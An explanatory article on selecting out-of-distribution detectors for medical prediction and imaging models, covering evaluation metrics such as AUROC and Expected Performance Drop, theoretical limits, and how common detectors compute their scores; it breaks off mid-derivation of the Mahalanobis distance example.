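# How to choose an out-of-distribution detector for a medical dataset

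## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and why choose one for each dataset?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that checks each new input to a machine-learning model and warns when the input looks unlike the model's training data. In medicine, the input is usually a patient's record or a scan, and the model might predict a death, name a disease or outline a tumour. The detector provides a separate score that helps a hospital decide whether to use the model's output.

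In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) worked with a task from Amsterdam University Medical Center, predicting whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. A model for this task is trained on records from each patient's last day in intensive care, because doctors would consult it only when they were already considering discharge. If somebody runs it on a woman who is still on a ventilator, her oxygen settings, sedation score and blood gases will differ from those of patients about to leave. The model will still return a number, say a 3% risk, with nothing on the screen to show that it is worthless.

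A model can give a confident prediction for a record unlike any in its training data. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, whatever the record. A very strange record can produce an extreme sum, which puts the output close to 0 or 1 and looks like certainty. Neural networks have the same fault. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers can be highly confident in regions where they had no training data. In medical imaging, *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* describes models that fail on anomalous images while assigning high certainty to their outputs. The confidence of the downstream model (the clinical model that the detector protects) is therefore not a reliable sign that a record resembles its training data.

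### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the novelty score

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population and process as the downstream model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) expresses this using P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y in training, and P<sub>test</sub>(X, Y), their joint distribution in use. The new data are ID when the two distributions are equal and OOD when they differ.

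This definition depends on where a case came from, but the detector receives only the case itself. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat the task as a hypothesis test on a single sample, where the null hypothesis is that the record came from the training distribution. The two populations can overlap, since an eligible patient can look odd and a patient from an entirely different hospital can look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues proved that when the populations overlap, every test makes some mistakes, even one with exact knowledge of the training distribution.

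The detector gives each input x a novelty score, f(x), which is higher the less x resembles the training data. Somebody must also pick a threshold, λ. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) uses this rule for intensive-care records, where the detector flags x if f(x) is at least λ and otherwise lets it through. A hospital might withhold the model's prediction for a flagged patient and leave the judgement to a doctor.

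### Kinds of difference

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes two ways inputs can differ from the training data, covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning, so P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) give the example of a child's chest X-ray sent to a model trained on adults. The model may well identify fluid around the child's lung correctly, because that label means the same thing in children and adults.

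Semantic shift means that a class or disease appears that the training labels did not include. If a classifier can answer only "lung opacity" or "pleural effusion" and the patient has a different disease, neither answer is correct, however good the image. Hong and colleagues add a third type for medical images, contextual shift, in which the kind of scan or the part of the body is wrong, such as when someone gives a chest CT slice to an X-ray classifier. The ventilated woman's case is harder to categorize. Her measurements have shifted, but the question of readmission also does not apply to her, since she has not left intensive care.

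Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, while far-OOD inputs are plainly different. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) give a patient with an atypical combination of diseases as a near-OOD case and a completely broken sensor as a far-OOD one. They expected a deployed system to encounter the atypical patient much more often.

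Data from a broken sensor is usually easier to detect than data from an atypical patient. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) assumes that separating photographs of the back of the eye from other images may be fairly straightforward, because clinics take these photographs with dedicated devices under standard conditions. Success at this task is little evidence that a detector will also recognise an atypical patient.

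### Counting the mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD cases that it fails to flag. Suppose a detector gives these novelty scores to ten patients:

| Group | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID patients | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 |
| Five OOD patients | 0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the detector wrongly flags one of the five ID patients (0.70), a false-alarm rate of 20%. It misses two of the five OOD patients (0.25 and 0.50), a miss rate of 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 raises the false-alarm rate to 40% and reduces the miss rate to 20%. The detector catches all five OOD patients only when the threshold drops to 0.25, and it then also flags three of the five ID patients.

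None of these pairs of figures describes the detector by itself, because each depends on the threshold. The usual summary that does not is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD cases caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case scores higher than a randomly chosen ID case, so for ten patients one can work it out by hand. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID patient. The OOD patient at 0.25 outscores two ID patients. Those at 0.50 and 0.60 outscore four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 outscore all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 pairs in the right order, and the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. (A tie would count as half.)

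A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 does worse than chance because it tends to give familiar cases higher scores than unfamiliar ones. The AUROC has weaknesses as a basis for choosing a detector, but most studies report it.

### Why one detector cannot serve every dataset

Detectors fall into two broad families. Post-hoc detectors compute the novelty score from the outputs or internal representations of the already trained downstream model. Density-based detectors use a separate model of the training inputs and score how poorly a new input fits it.

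Either kind reduces a record with dozens of measurements, or an image with many pixels, to one number. This discards information, and what it discards amounts to an assumption about which differences matter.

For example, suppose a detector's novelty score is the distance of a patient's heart rate from 80 beats a minute, and the training patients' heart rates are spread symmetrically around 80. On a new ward, everybody's heart rate is above 80, but the distances from 80 have the same distribution as in the training patients. The detector therefore flags the same share of both groups at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. Using the raw heart rate as the score would raise the AUROC to 0.75 on this ward, but lower it to 0.25 on a ward where everybody's heart rate is below 80 by the same distances.

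Zhang and colleagues proved that, except in degenerate cases, any novelty score does no better than guessing on some populations that differ from the training population. Better data or a larger network does not remove the problem, because the proof holds even when the training distribution is known exactly.

Flagging patients with low probability density does not avoid the choice of detector, because density depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the training data have a density of 0.004 at a creatinine level of 50 and 0.002 at a level of 200, so a patient at 200 looks rarer. Recording creatinine as its natural logarithm multiplies each density by the level, which gives 0.2 at 50 and 0.4 at 200. Now the patient at 50 looks rarer, though neither patient has changed. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) use such changes of variable to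 conclude that density-based detection rests on strong assumptions that people seldom state.

Impossibility theorems of this sort cover every conceivable population, but a hospital will meet only some of them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) proved several more impossibility results but noted that the conditions behind some of them may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reached more hopeful conclusions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that if some minimum gap separates all ID inputs from all OOD inputs, a suitable method will succeed given enough training data, although no fixed amount is enough for every case unless the ID data also stay within a bounded region. If the two groups do not overlap but have no guaranteed gap between them, success is not assured even with unlimited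 data.

This is consistent with what Azizmalayeri and colleagues found on two public collections of intensive-care records, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Several detectors distinguished one collection from the other almost perfectly. But when the OOD patients came from the same collection as the training patients and differed only in being younger, all the detectors did little better than chance. The theory does not predict these numbers, but it explains why success on far-OOD data does not guarantee success on near-OOD data.

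Experiments agree with the proofs. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared well-known detectors, each presented by its inventors as the best available, on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and found none inherently better than the others. Azizmalayeri and colleagues later found that the rankings of detectors also change within intensive-care data. A normalizing flow, a type of density-based detector, reached an AUROC of 1.00 when it was trained on eICU and had to flag MIMIC-IV patients. When the two datasets were swapped, it reached 0.87, behind a plain autoencoder at close to 1.00. When it was trained on patients in a cardiovascular unit and had to flag patients from other units, it fell to 0.32, while the best detector reached 0.80.

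The performance of newer methods still varies widely between datasets. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) ran nine detectors on the same unaltered image model. One that compares each image with the names of the known classes had an AUROC of 0.977 on nature photographs but 0.312 on colorectal tissue. An AUROC of 0.312 means that, in about 69 of every 100 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar tissue image, the detector rated the familiar image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. The best detector on tissue, with an AUROC of 0.796, was a Mahalanobis detector, which measures an image's distance from the training data in the model's internal representation.

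Wisell and Sekeh take this as proof that no fixed choice is safe, but their claim calls for some caution because they are proposing a system that picks detectors automatically. The Mahalanobis detector also scored 0.931 on the nature photographs, but there is a reason not to use it everywhere. According to the survey by Hong and colleagues, detectors of this type tend to do well when the scan is of the wrong kind and poorly when the disease is new. On one of the tissue collections that Wisell and Sekeh tried, the best of the nine detectors reached only 0.542 with that image model, so some datasets may have no candidate worth using.

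### The selection problem

If neither theory nor reputation can identify the best detector for a dataset, developers have to test the candidates. They can't test a detector on every input it might receive, so they have to decide which OOD cases to try. Winkens and colleagues call this a subjective design choice. It matters even before the comparison starts, because developers often tune a detector's settings on a sample of OOD data. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that performance can vary significantly with the sample they pick.

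Zadorozhny and colleagues observed that developers working with health records routinely evaluate a predictive model on each new dataset, but had no established way to evaluate the detector that screens its inputs. In their version of the task, developers have one training dataset, several candidate detectors and several OOD test groups, which are defined sets of patients whom the detector should flag and whom the developers keep out of training. They compute each detector's AUROC on each group and use these scores to choose a detector. Zadorozhny and colleagues left open how to combine a detector's scores across groups when one detector scores higher than another on some groups and lower on others, and said that the answer depends on the application.

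Filling in the grid is only part of the work. Somebody choosing a detector has to settle roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Should the alarm mean "this patient is unusual" or "this prediction is probably wrong"?
2. Which detectors suit the type, size and class balance of the data?
3. Can a published benchmark narrow the field, or even decide the matter?
4. Which patients or images should make up the test groups, and where will they come from?
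5. How should one compare the scores, given that the AUROC leaves things out?
6. Where should the threshold go, and which patients will bear the false alarms?
7. Can a clinician see why the detector flagged a case, while there is still time to act on it?
8. What evidence should exist before the detector runs on real patients?
9. Taking all of this together, which detector should the hospital or developer adopt, if any?

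## Should the detector flag unusual patients or likely errors?

A hospital might want an alarm for any of three reasons. The patient or image may fall outside the model's intended use, as with the ventilated woman whose discharge nobody was considering. The input may be OOD, even if that does no harm. Or the model's output may be wrong.

Developers have to choose among these targets before they compare detectors, because the target determines which flags count as correct. They can check a flag for intended use by comparing the patient with the model's stated purpose. Checking a flag for a shift requires knowing where the case came from. Checking a flag for an error requires the right answer, such as whether the patient died or where an expert would have drawn the edge of the tumour.

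Intended use is the easiest target to write down, and simple rules can enforce part of it without a detector. For example, a rule can withhold the discharge prediction from any patient whose record shows they are still on a ventilator. A detector is meant to catch the mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, who wanted detectors to reject unrelated images, incorrectly prepared images, and images showing a condition or artefact absent from the training data. An unrelated image is plainly a misuse of the model, but a doctor who ordered a scan for a patient with an unfamiliar disease may have used the model exactly as intended.

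### Unusual inputs with correct outputs, and the reverse

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) trained a model to outline vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour near the inner ear. All the brain MRIs in the training data contained one, so the scans of healthy brains they then gave the model were OOD. The model can still get these scans right by outlining nothing.

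It mostly seems to have done so. A second paper, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023), measured the model's performance with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 when two outlines do not overlap to 1 when they match perfectly. The average was only 0.07 lower on the healthy brains than on ordinary test scans. A detector based on image brightness separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. That is an excellent result for detecting shifts, but somebody looking for errors would get many alarms about scans that the model, on average, handled nearly as well as usual.

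A patient can also have an unexpected outcome without being unusual. Suppose a model gives 100 similar heart patients a 3% risk of death, and three of them die. Their records may look no different from those of the other 97, in which case no novelty score can pick them out. It isn't clear that the model was wrong about them, since a 3% risk means that about three in 100 such patients will die. Hong and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the data themselves and further training cannot reduce it. They add that a model can also be uncertain about an ID case because the model is deficient.

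| Case | Outside the intended use? | Shifted from the training data? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilated woman, discharge model | Yes | Yes | There is no right answer yet |
| Healthy brain, schwannoma model outlines nothing | Only if the model is meant for measuring known tumours | Yes | No |
| Brain with a glioblastoma, schwannoma model outlines nothing | Arguably | Yes | Not according to the model's labels |
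| Ordinary-looking heart patient, given a low risk, dies | No | No | Debatable |
| Chest CT from a new scanner, model misses a nodule | No | Yes | Yes |

The glioblastoma row is the most troubling case in the table. A glioblastoma is a malignant brain tumour, and a model that outlines only schwannomas is correct to leave it blank. But a doctor who reads the blank output as "no tumour" will be badly misled. Counting errors misses this harm, as it does any harm that the model's labels can't represent.

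The problem is worse for classifiers, because a classifier has no correct answer for a disease outside its labels, so nobody can measure how much its performance fell. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that a segmentation model can assign anything unfamiliar to the background, so researchers can score its output on almost any scan.

### Should a harmless shift count?

Researchers disagree most about covariate shift, such as a change of scanner. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark built on everyday photographs, has a setting that treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, so flagging a shifted image of a known class counts as a false alarm. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, its developers argue that this setting tests both generalization and OOD detection.

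Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to measure the two abilities separately, and they want medical detectors to distinguish shifted images from ID ones. They argue that medical training data are often scarce or inaccessible because of privacy rules, so developers may be unable to train a model that works well with every scanner. Detecting the shift may then be more useful than trying to train a model to handle it. In their benchmark, for instance, a detector has to separate smoky surgical images from clear ones.

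This choice can determine whether a detector's flags count as successes or false alarms. Suppose it flags 60 of 100 chest X-rays from a new machine. If the X-rays count as in-distribution, all 60 flags are false alarms. If they count as out-of-distribution, the flags are successes and the other 40 X-rays are misses. Adjusting the detector to flag 90 would make it look worse under the first rule and better under the second.

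In practice, both sides consider performance. Hong and colleagues relay the view that a shift should count only when it affects something the model is supposed to predict. On this view, a familiar object against a new background is OOD for a model that classifies scenes but not for one that classifies objects. Gutbrod and colleagues treat images from a different context as near-OOD if they differ enough that one would expect unreliable classification. They count CT scans as near-OOD for a model trained on MRI, even though the scans show the same people with the same diagnoses. Their boundary between a mild shift and an OOD image therefore depends partly on whether they expect the model to make errors.

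Such guesses are risky, because a change of hospital can make one model useless and barely affect another. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tests a mortality model on outside intensive-care databases without any local adaptation. The model's AUROC for predicting death was 0.834 on eICU and 0.868 on HiRID, but 0.489 on a database from Amsterdam, slightly worse than guessing. The paper cites earlier work by Lim and colleagues, who reported an AUROC of about 0.87 on an Amsterdam database for a different mortality model, also unadapted. The two models differ in more than one respect, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap. Still, a hospital in Amsterdam could not have told from the size of the shift alone which result to expect.

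This seems to me the best argument for flagging covariate shift.

A detector can raise an alarm on the first day at a new hospital, before enough deaths have occurred to show whether the model is failing. But staff must deal with every alarm, including those about patients for whom the model works well.

### Do unusual patients get worse predictions?

A detector that flags unusual patients will also flag likely errors only if the model predicts less accurately for those patients. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* relies on this link to assess whether a readmission model might fail at another hospital. It trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it, on each hospital's data and used the rebuilding error as a novelty score.

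Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) test the link directly in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, using a Dutch registry of patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They took the five hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 people in all, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. For each hospital, they trained a logistic regression on the other four to predict these deaths, then tested it on the hospital left out. An autoencoder gave each patient at that hospital a novelty score, and patients who scored above the 90th percentile of the other four hospitals' scores counted as OOD.

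The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). The score was markedly worse for the OOD patients than for the rest at all five hospitals. Error also tended to rise across ten equal groups of patients, ordered from least to most unusual. At hospital 4, it rose gradually and then jumped in the most unusual group.

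The unusual patients' Brier score could be worse because they were sicker, even if the model's predictions were perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, while one of 10% has an expected score of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. But the two groups also differed in AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, so a difference in how sick the patients were probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

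A novelty score computed only from a patient's record can't detect when patients with the same recorded characteristics have a different chance of dying at another hospital. This may have happened at hospital 5. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweighted the patients at each test hospital to match the characteristics of those at the training hospitals. For hospitals 1, 3 and 4, this reduced or removed the gap between the model's performance there and its performance on training-hospital patients, but a clear gap remained at hospital 5. The death rate at hospital 5 was 2.7%, against 3.4% at the other four, and reweighting raised it only to 2.8%.

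The right response to an unusual patient also depends on where the model will be used. Suppose the model tested at hospital 4 is used only at the four hospitals that supplied its training data. Very unusual patients should appear there only occasionally, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend flagging them and withholding the prediction. If hospital 4 wants to adopt the model, however, a detector would withhold predictions from many of its patients, because a substantial share of them fell in the OOD group, as at hospitals 1 and 5. The researchers advise adapting the model in that situation. They consider a detector sufficient at hospitals 2 and 3, where the OOD group was small.

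A doctoral thesis from July 2026, Azizmalayeri's *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, reports the same pattern in two other applications. Predictions were worse for OOD patients in intensive-care benchmarking, which compares the quality of units, and in predicting which patients will fall. These errors could affect judgements of a unit's quality and decisions about preventing falls, according to the thesis. Its abstract does not give the size of either effect, and the full text is under embargo until July 2028. One chapter has the same title as the heart-valve study, so the thesis and that study are not independent evidence, and a replication by a different group would be valuable.

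### Counting only the damage

If you care about errors, you can also rank detectors by Expected Performance Drop (EPD), the average loss in the downstream model's performance caused by OOD cases that the detector lets through. Vasiliuk and colleagues, who proposed EPD, call a scan abnormal only if it has a discernible effect on that performance.

The calculation starts with the model's average score on ID test cases, S<sub>0</sub>. If the model scores S(x, y) on an OOD image x with the correct outline y, the loss on that image is S<sub>0</sub> − S(x, y). Next, one sets the detector's threshold so that 95% of the ID test cases pass, which gives every detector the same false-alarm rate of 5%. If the detector flags an OOD image, nobody uses the model's output, and the loss counts as zero. Averaging over all the OOD images gives

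EPD = E<sub>OOD</sub>[(S<sub>0</sub> − S(x, y)) · 1[x is not flagged]],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Put another way, EPD is the miss rate multiplied by the average loss among the missed cases. Lower is better. A detector that flagged everything would have an EPD of zero, but the threshold rule excludes it because it would also flag every ID case.

Suppose S<sub>0</sub> is 0.80 and a hospital has ten scans from a new scanner. The model fails badly on two of them, with a score of 0.30, and does almost as well as usual on the other eight, with 0.78.

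| Scans flagged | Miss rate | Average loss among missed scans | EPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two bad ones | 80% | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Only the eight good ones | 20% | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| None | 100% | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The detector that flags the eight good scans is four times better by miss rate, but the one that flags the two bad scans is about six times better by EPD.

Vasiliuk and colleagues applied EPD to seven detectors from their earlier benchmark, using one model that outlines lung nodules on CT and the schwannoma model on MRI. These are the averages across five kinds of shift on CT and six on MRI, with Dice as the performance score:

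| Detector | What the novelty score uses | CT AUROC | CT EPD | MRI AUROC | MRI EPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHF | Distribution of brightness in the scan | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVD | Distance from the nearest training scan in the model's compressed internal features | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| G-ODIN | A modified output layer | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement between repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
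| Ensemble | Disagreement among five models | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| MOOD-1 | A separate network trained to find artificial anomalies | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Entropy | The model's uncertainty within its own outline | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| No detector | | | 0.38 | | 0.05 |

On CT, MOOD-1 ranks sixth of the seven detectors by AUROC but first by EPD, where lower is better. Averaging the published figures for the individual shifts gives an EPD of about 0.156 for MOOD-1, 0.158 for SVD and 0.160 for IHF, which is a tie for most purposes. The comparison with Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble is more convincing, because their AUROCs are almost the same as MOOD-1's but their EPDs are about 50% higher.

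The two measures can diverge widely, as they did on the CT scans from new scanners. MOOD-1 had an AUROC of 0.51 on these scans, practically chance, yet it reduced the loss from 0.32 to 0.23. Flagging 5% of the scans at random would have left the loss at about 0.30. IHF had a much better AUROC of 0.73 but reduced the loss only to 0.27.

On MRI, entropy has the worst AUROC and the best EPD. This is probably because Vasiliuk and colleagues gave a scan the lowest possible novelty score whenever the model outlined nothing. The model should outline nothing in healthy brains or brains with a glioblastoma, so the detector passes many OOD scans that the model has handled correctly. This hurts its AUROC but not its EPD. The EPD can even fall below zero if the model performs better on the scans that pass than on the average ID scan.

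G-ODIN has a mean AUROC of 0.89 on MRI, but its EPD of 0.06 is slightly worse than the 0.05 with no detector. A detector with a high AUROC can still worsen EPD if it flags scans on which the model does better than its ID average, which removes good results from the calculation, or if it requires changes to the downstream model that make its outlines worse. G-ODIN alters the model's output layer, but the published averages do not show how much each cause contributed.

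### What EPD leaves out

EPD removes the need to draw an arbitrary line between harmful and harmless shifts, but it depends on several other arbitrary choices, including the measure of performance. When Vasiliuk and colleagues replaced Dice on the CT scans with the number of false nodules per scan, the ensemble came first and MOOD-1 fell from first to sixth. A hospital that wants to avoid unnecessary follow-up scans would therefore pick a different detector from one that wants accurate outlines.

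The mix of OOD cases matters just as much. MOOD-1 has the lower EPD on scans from new scanners, at 0.23 against 0.28 for SVD. SVD is far better on abdominal scans sent to the lung model by mistake, at 0.06 against 0.27. If a hospital's OOD cases were only of these two kinds, SVD would be the better choice once abdominal scans made up more than about 19% of them. Few hospitals know that proportion, and a plain average across test groups weights every kind of shift as if it were equally common.

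Someone also has to supply the correct answers for OOD cases. This is easy when the correct outline is blank, as with a liver scan sent to a lung-nodule model. For nodules on a new scanner, an expert has to draw the outlines. For the discharge model, the hospital has to wait seven days to learn what happened to each patient, and the ventilated woman has no outcome to compare with the prediction until she leaves intensive care.

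For daily use, EPD's most serious gap is that it does not penalize rejecting a shifted case that the model handles well. In the example with ten scans, flagging only the two bad ones gives an EPD of 0.016. Flagging all ten gives a better score of zero, but doctors then have to outline eight more scans by hand to avoid a loss of 0.02 on each. Rejecting a scan raises EPD only if the model did better on it than its ID average.

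A hospital could correct for this by adding a penalty for each flagged OOD scan. With a penalty of 0.05, the detector that flags two scans scores 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026, and the one that flags all ten scores 0.05. The detector that flags two has the lower (better) score whenever the penalty is above 0.02, which is the loss on each of the eight good scans. The hospital would have to choose the penalty using its own judgement about doctors' time, because EPD doesn't determine it.

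Retraining the model is sometimes better than adding a detector. Vasiliuk and colleagues retrained the CT model with distorted copies of its training scans, including noisy ones and ones with missing slices. Adding any of the seven detectors to this model made the result worse, as measured by false nodules. This is partly because the formula counts it against a detector when it flags a scan with fewer false nodules than the ID average. The comparison is still useful because AUROC can't show when a more robust model has made a detector unnecessary.

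### Errors among ordinary patients

EPD counts errors only on OOD cases, while failure detection counts them on all cases. Jaeger and colleagues (2023), in image classification, and Zenk and colleagues (2025), in medical segmentation, judge a detector by whether it flags the downstream model's errors, whatever their cause. A wrong output counts equally whether it comes from a blurred scan, an unfamiliar disease or an ordinary patient near the border between two diagnoses.

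The choice between flagging unusual patients and flagging likely errors can make a large difference when OOD cases are rare. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans, 50 of them OOD, and the model fails on 20 of the OOD scans and 95 of the 950 ID scans. A perfect OOD detector flags all 50 OOD scans but catches only 20 of the 115 failures. The other 95 reach the doctor without a warning, and neither the detector's AUROC nor its EPD reflects them.

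Developers who care mainly about errors still have reason to flag unusual patients. An error detector that works well on ordinary patients may give no warning about an unusual one, because methods for predicting errors often start from the model's own confidence, which is least trustworthy on inputs unlike the training data. Hong and colleagues note that most methods that train a network to estimate its own uncertainty learn only from ID data. They also cite work in which common uncertainty measures, including Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, failed to detect OOD inputs.

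Novelty scores do not reliably identify likely errors. Vasiliuk and colleagues checked whether scans with higher novelty scores also had worse outlines, and found a correlation only for certain detectors on certain datasets. A developer who wants one detector to flag both unusual patients and likely errors has to test it on ID cases that the model gets wrong as well as on OOD cases.

How people should respond to an alarm also depends on what it means. If it means the patient is outside the model's intended use, the doctor should disregard the output even if it looks sensible. If it means a likely error, the doctor can check the output against the scan and may decide to keep it. A run of alarms from a new scanner is mainly a problem for whoever maintains the model, because checking the scans one by one will not fix the cause.

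## Which detectors suit the data at hand?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 24 detectors on intensive-care records, more than anyone choosing one for a hospital will want to try. Most can be ruled out early, because every detector needs the downstream model's outputs, internal layers or training data, and makes assumptions that don't hold for some datasets. Deciding which to rule out requires knowing how each one computes its score.

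### Scores from the model's output

A classifier first computes a raw score f<sub>c</sub>(x), known as a logit, for each class c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p<sub>c</sub>(x) = exp(f<sub>c</sub>(x)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(f<sub>j</sub>(x)).

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability, subtracts the largest of these probabilities from 1 to get the novelty score, 1 − max<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub>(x). If the discharge model gives the ventilated woman a 3% risk, her largest probability is 0.97 and her novelty score is only 0.03. With two classes, the highest possible score is 0.5, which goes to patients with a 50% risk. These patients may be very ill but typical of the training data.

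The energy detector works on the logits themselves, with the score

E(x) = −ln Σ<sub>c</sub> exp(f<sub>c</sub>(x)).

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an input with logits of 2 and 0 gets the same probabilities as one with logits of 10 and 8 (88% and 12%). Their energies are −2.1 and −10.1, so the energy detector rates the first input as more novel. The detector relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits.

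An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, and its detector measures how much they disagree. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, describe three such measures. Class variance is the variance of each class's probability across the models, averaged over the classes. Predictive entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the models' average prediction p̄. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that each model has by itself:

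I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> H(p<sup>(k)</sup>), for K models.

Suppose one of two models gives a patient a 90% risk of death and the other gives 10%, while both give a second patient 50%. The average is 50% for each patient, so the predictive entropy is 0.69 for both. For the first patient, mutual information is 0.37 and class variance is 0.16, while both measures are zero for the second. A developer who wants to measure disagreement between models should therefore avoid predictive entropy. The same formulas work for Monte Carlo dropout, which gets its different predictions from a single network.

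### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

All these scores inherit a weakness from the underlying networks. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, within each of which every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

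If we multiply all of a record's values by a larger and larger number, the record eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. Within that region, the gap between two logits changes linearly with distance. If the gap between "dies" and "survives" is 0.5t − 1 for a patient t standard deviations from the average, the predicted risk of death is 73% at t = 4, 98% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 20, even if the training data include nobody beyond t = 4.

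Hein and colleagues proved that the probability of some class approaches 1 as an input moves farther out in almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to make a model less confident, only delays this effect. Energy has the same problem if the largest logit is growing, because a larger logit means a lower energy.

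Ulmer and Cinà extended the argument to a single feature that moves away from the training data while the others stay the same. This can happen when a hospital laboratory reports glucose in different units, which multiplies every value by 18. They showed that maximum softmax probability, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values as the feature grows, even for an ensemble. These values can still indicate high uncertainty, since two models in an ensemble may converge to opposite answers. But the scores stop responding to distance, and they may not indicate more uncertainty than the scores of ordinary patients.

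The proof does not cover some cases that arise in practice. It requires every weight in the outer region to be non-zero, which fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature in question. In Ulmer and Cinà's synthetic example, this affected about 6% of the points they plotted. An ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members was also less prone to large areas of constant uncertainty. The proof also excludes categorical features, such as blood group, because they cannot grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded too, so Hein's theorem does not apply directly to images, although image classifiers can also be overconfident.

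For health records, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommended density-based detectors over ones based on the model's uncertainty, but that advice now looks too broad. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that several output-based detectors did worse than guessing on far-OOD patients when the downstream model was one of two conventional networks. With a transformer as the downstream model, every detector beat guessing on the same task. Detectors that measured distance inside the network also did better than those that relied on its output.

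### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns each input into a series of internal representations, one per layer. A distance-based detector takes one of them, usually from the last layer before the output, and treats it as a list of features φ(x). The Mahalanobis detector then works as follows. It averages the features of the training cases in each class c to get a mean, μ<sub>c</sub>. It also estimates a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together. The novelty score of a new case is its squared distance from the nearest class mean, adjusted for that variation:

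M(x) = min<sub>c</sub> (φ(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (φ(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>).

The adjustment lets the detector flag an odd combination of ordinary values. Suppose there is one class and the only features are systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The training patients have a mean systolic pressure of 120 with a standard deviation of 15, and a mean diastolic pressure of 75 with a standard deviation of 10. The two pressures have a correlation of 0.8, because people with high systolic pressure usually have high diastolic pressure too.

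One new patient has a pressure of 135/85 and another has 135/65. Every one of these values is exactly one standard deviation from its mean, so a check of each feature by itself would treat the two patients alike. Write z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> for the distances from the mean in standard deviations, and r for the correlation. With two features, the formula becomes

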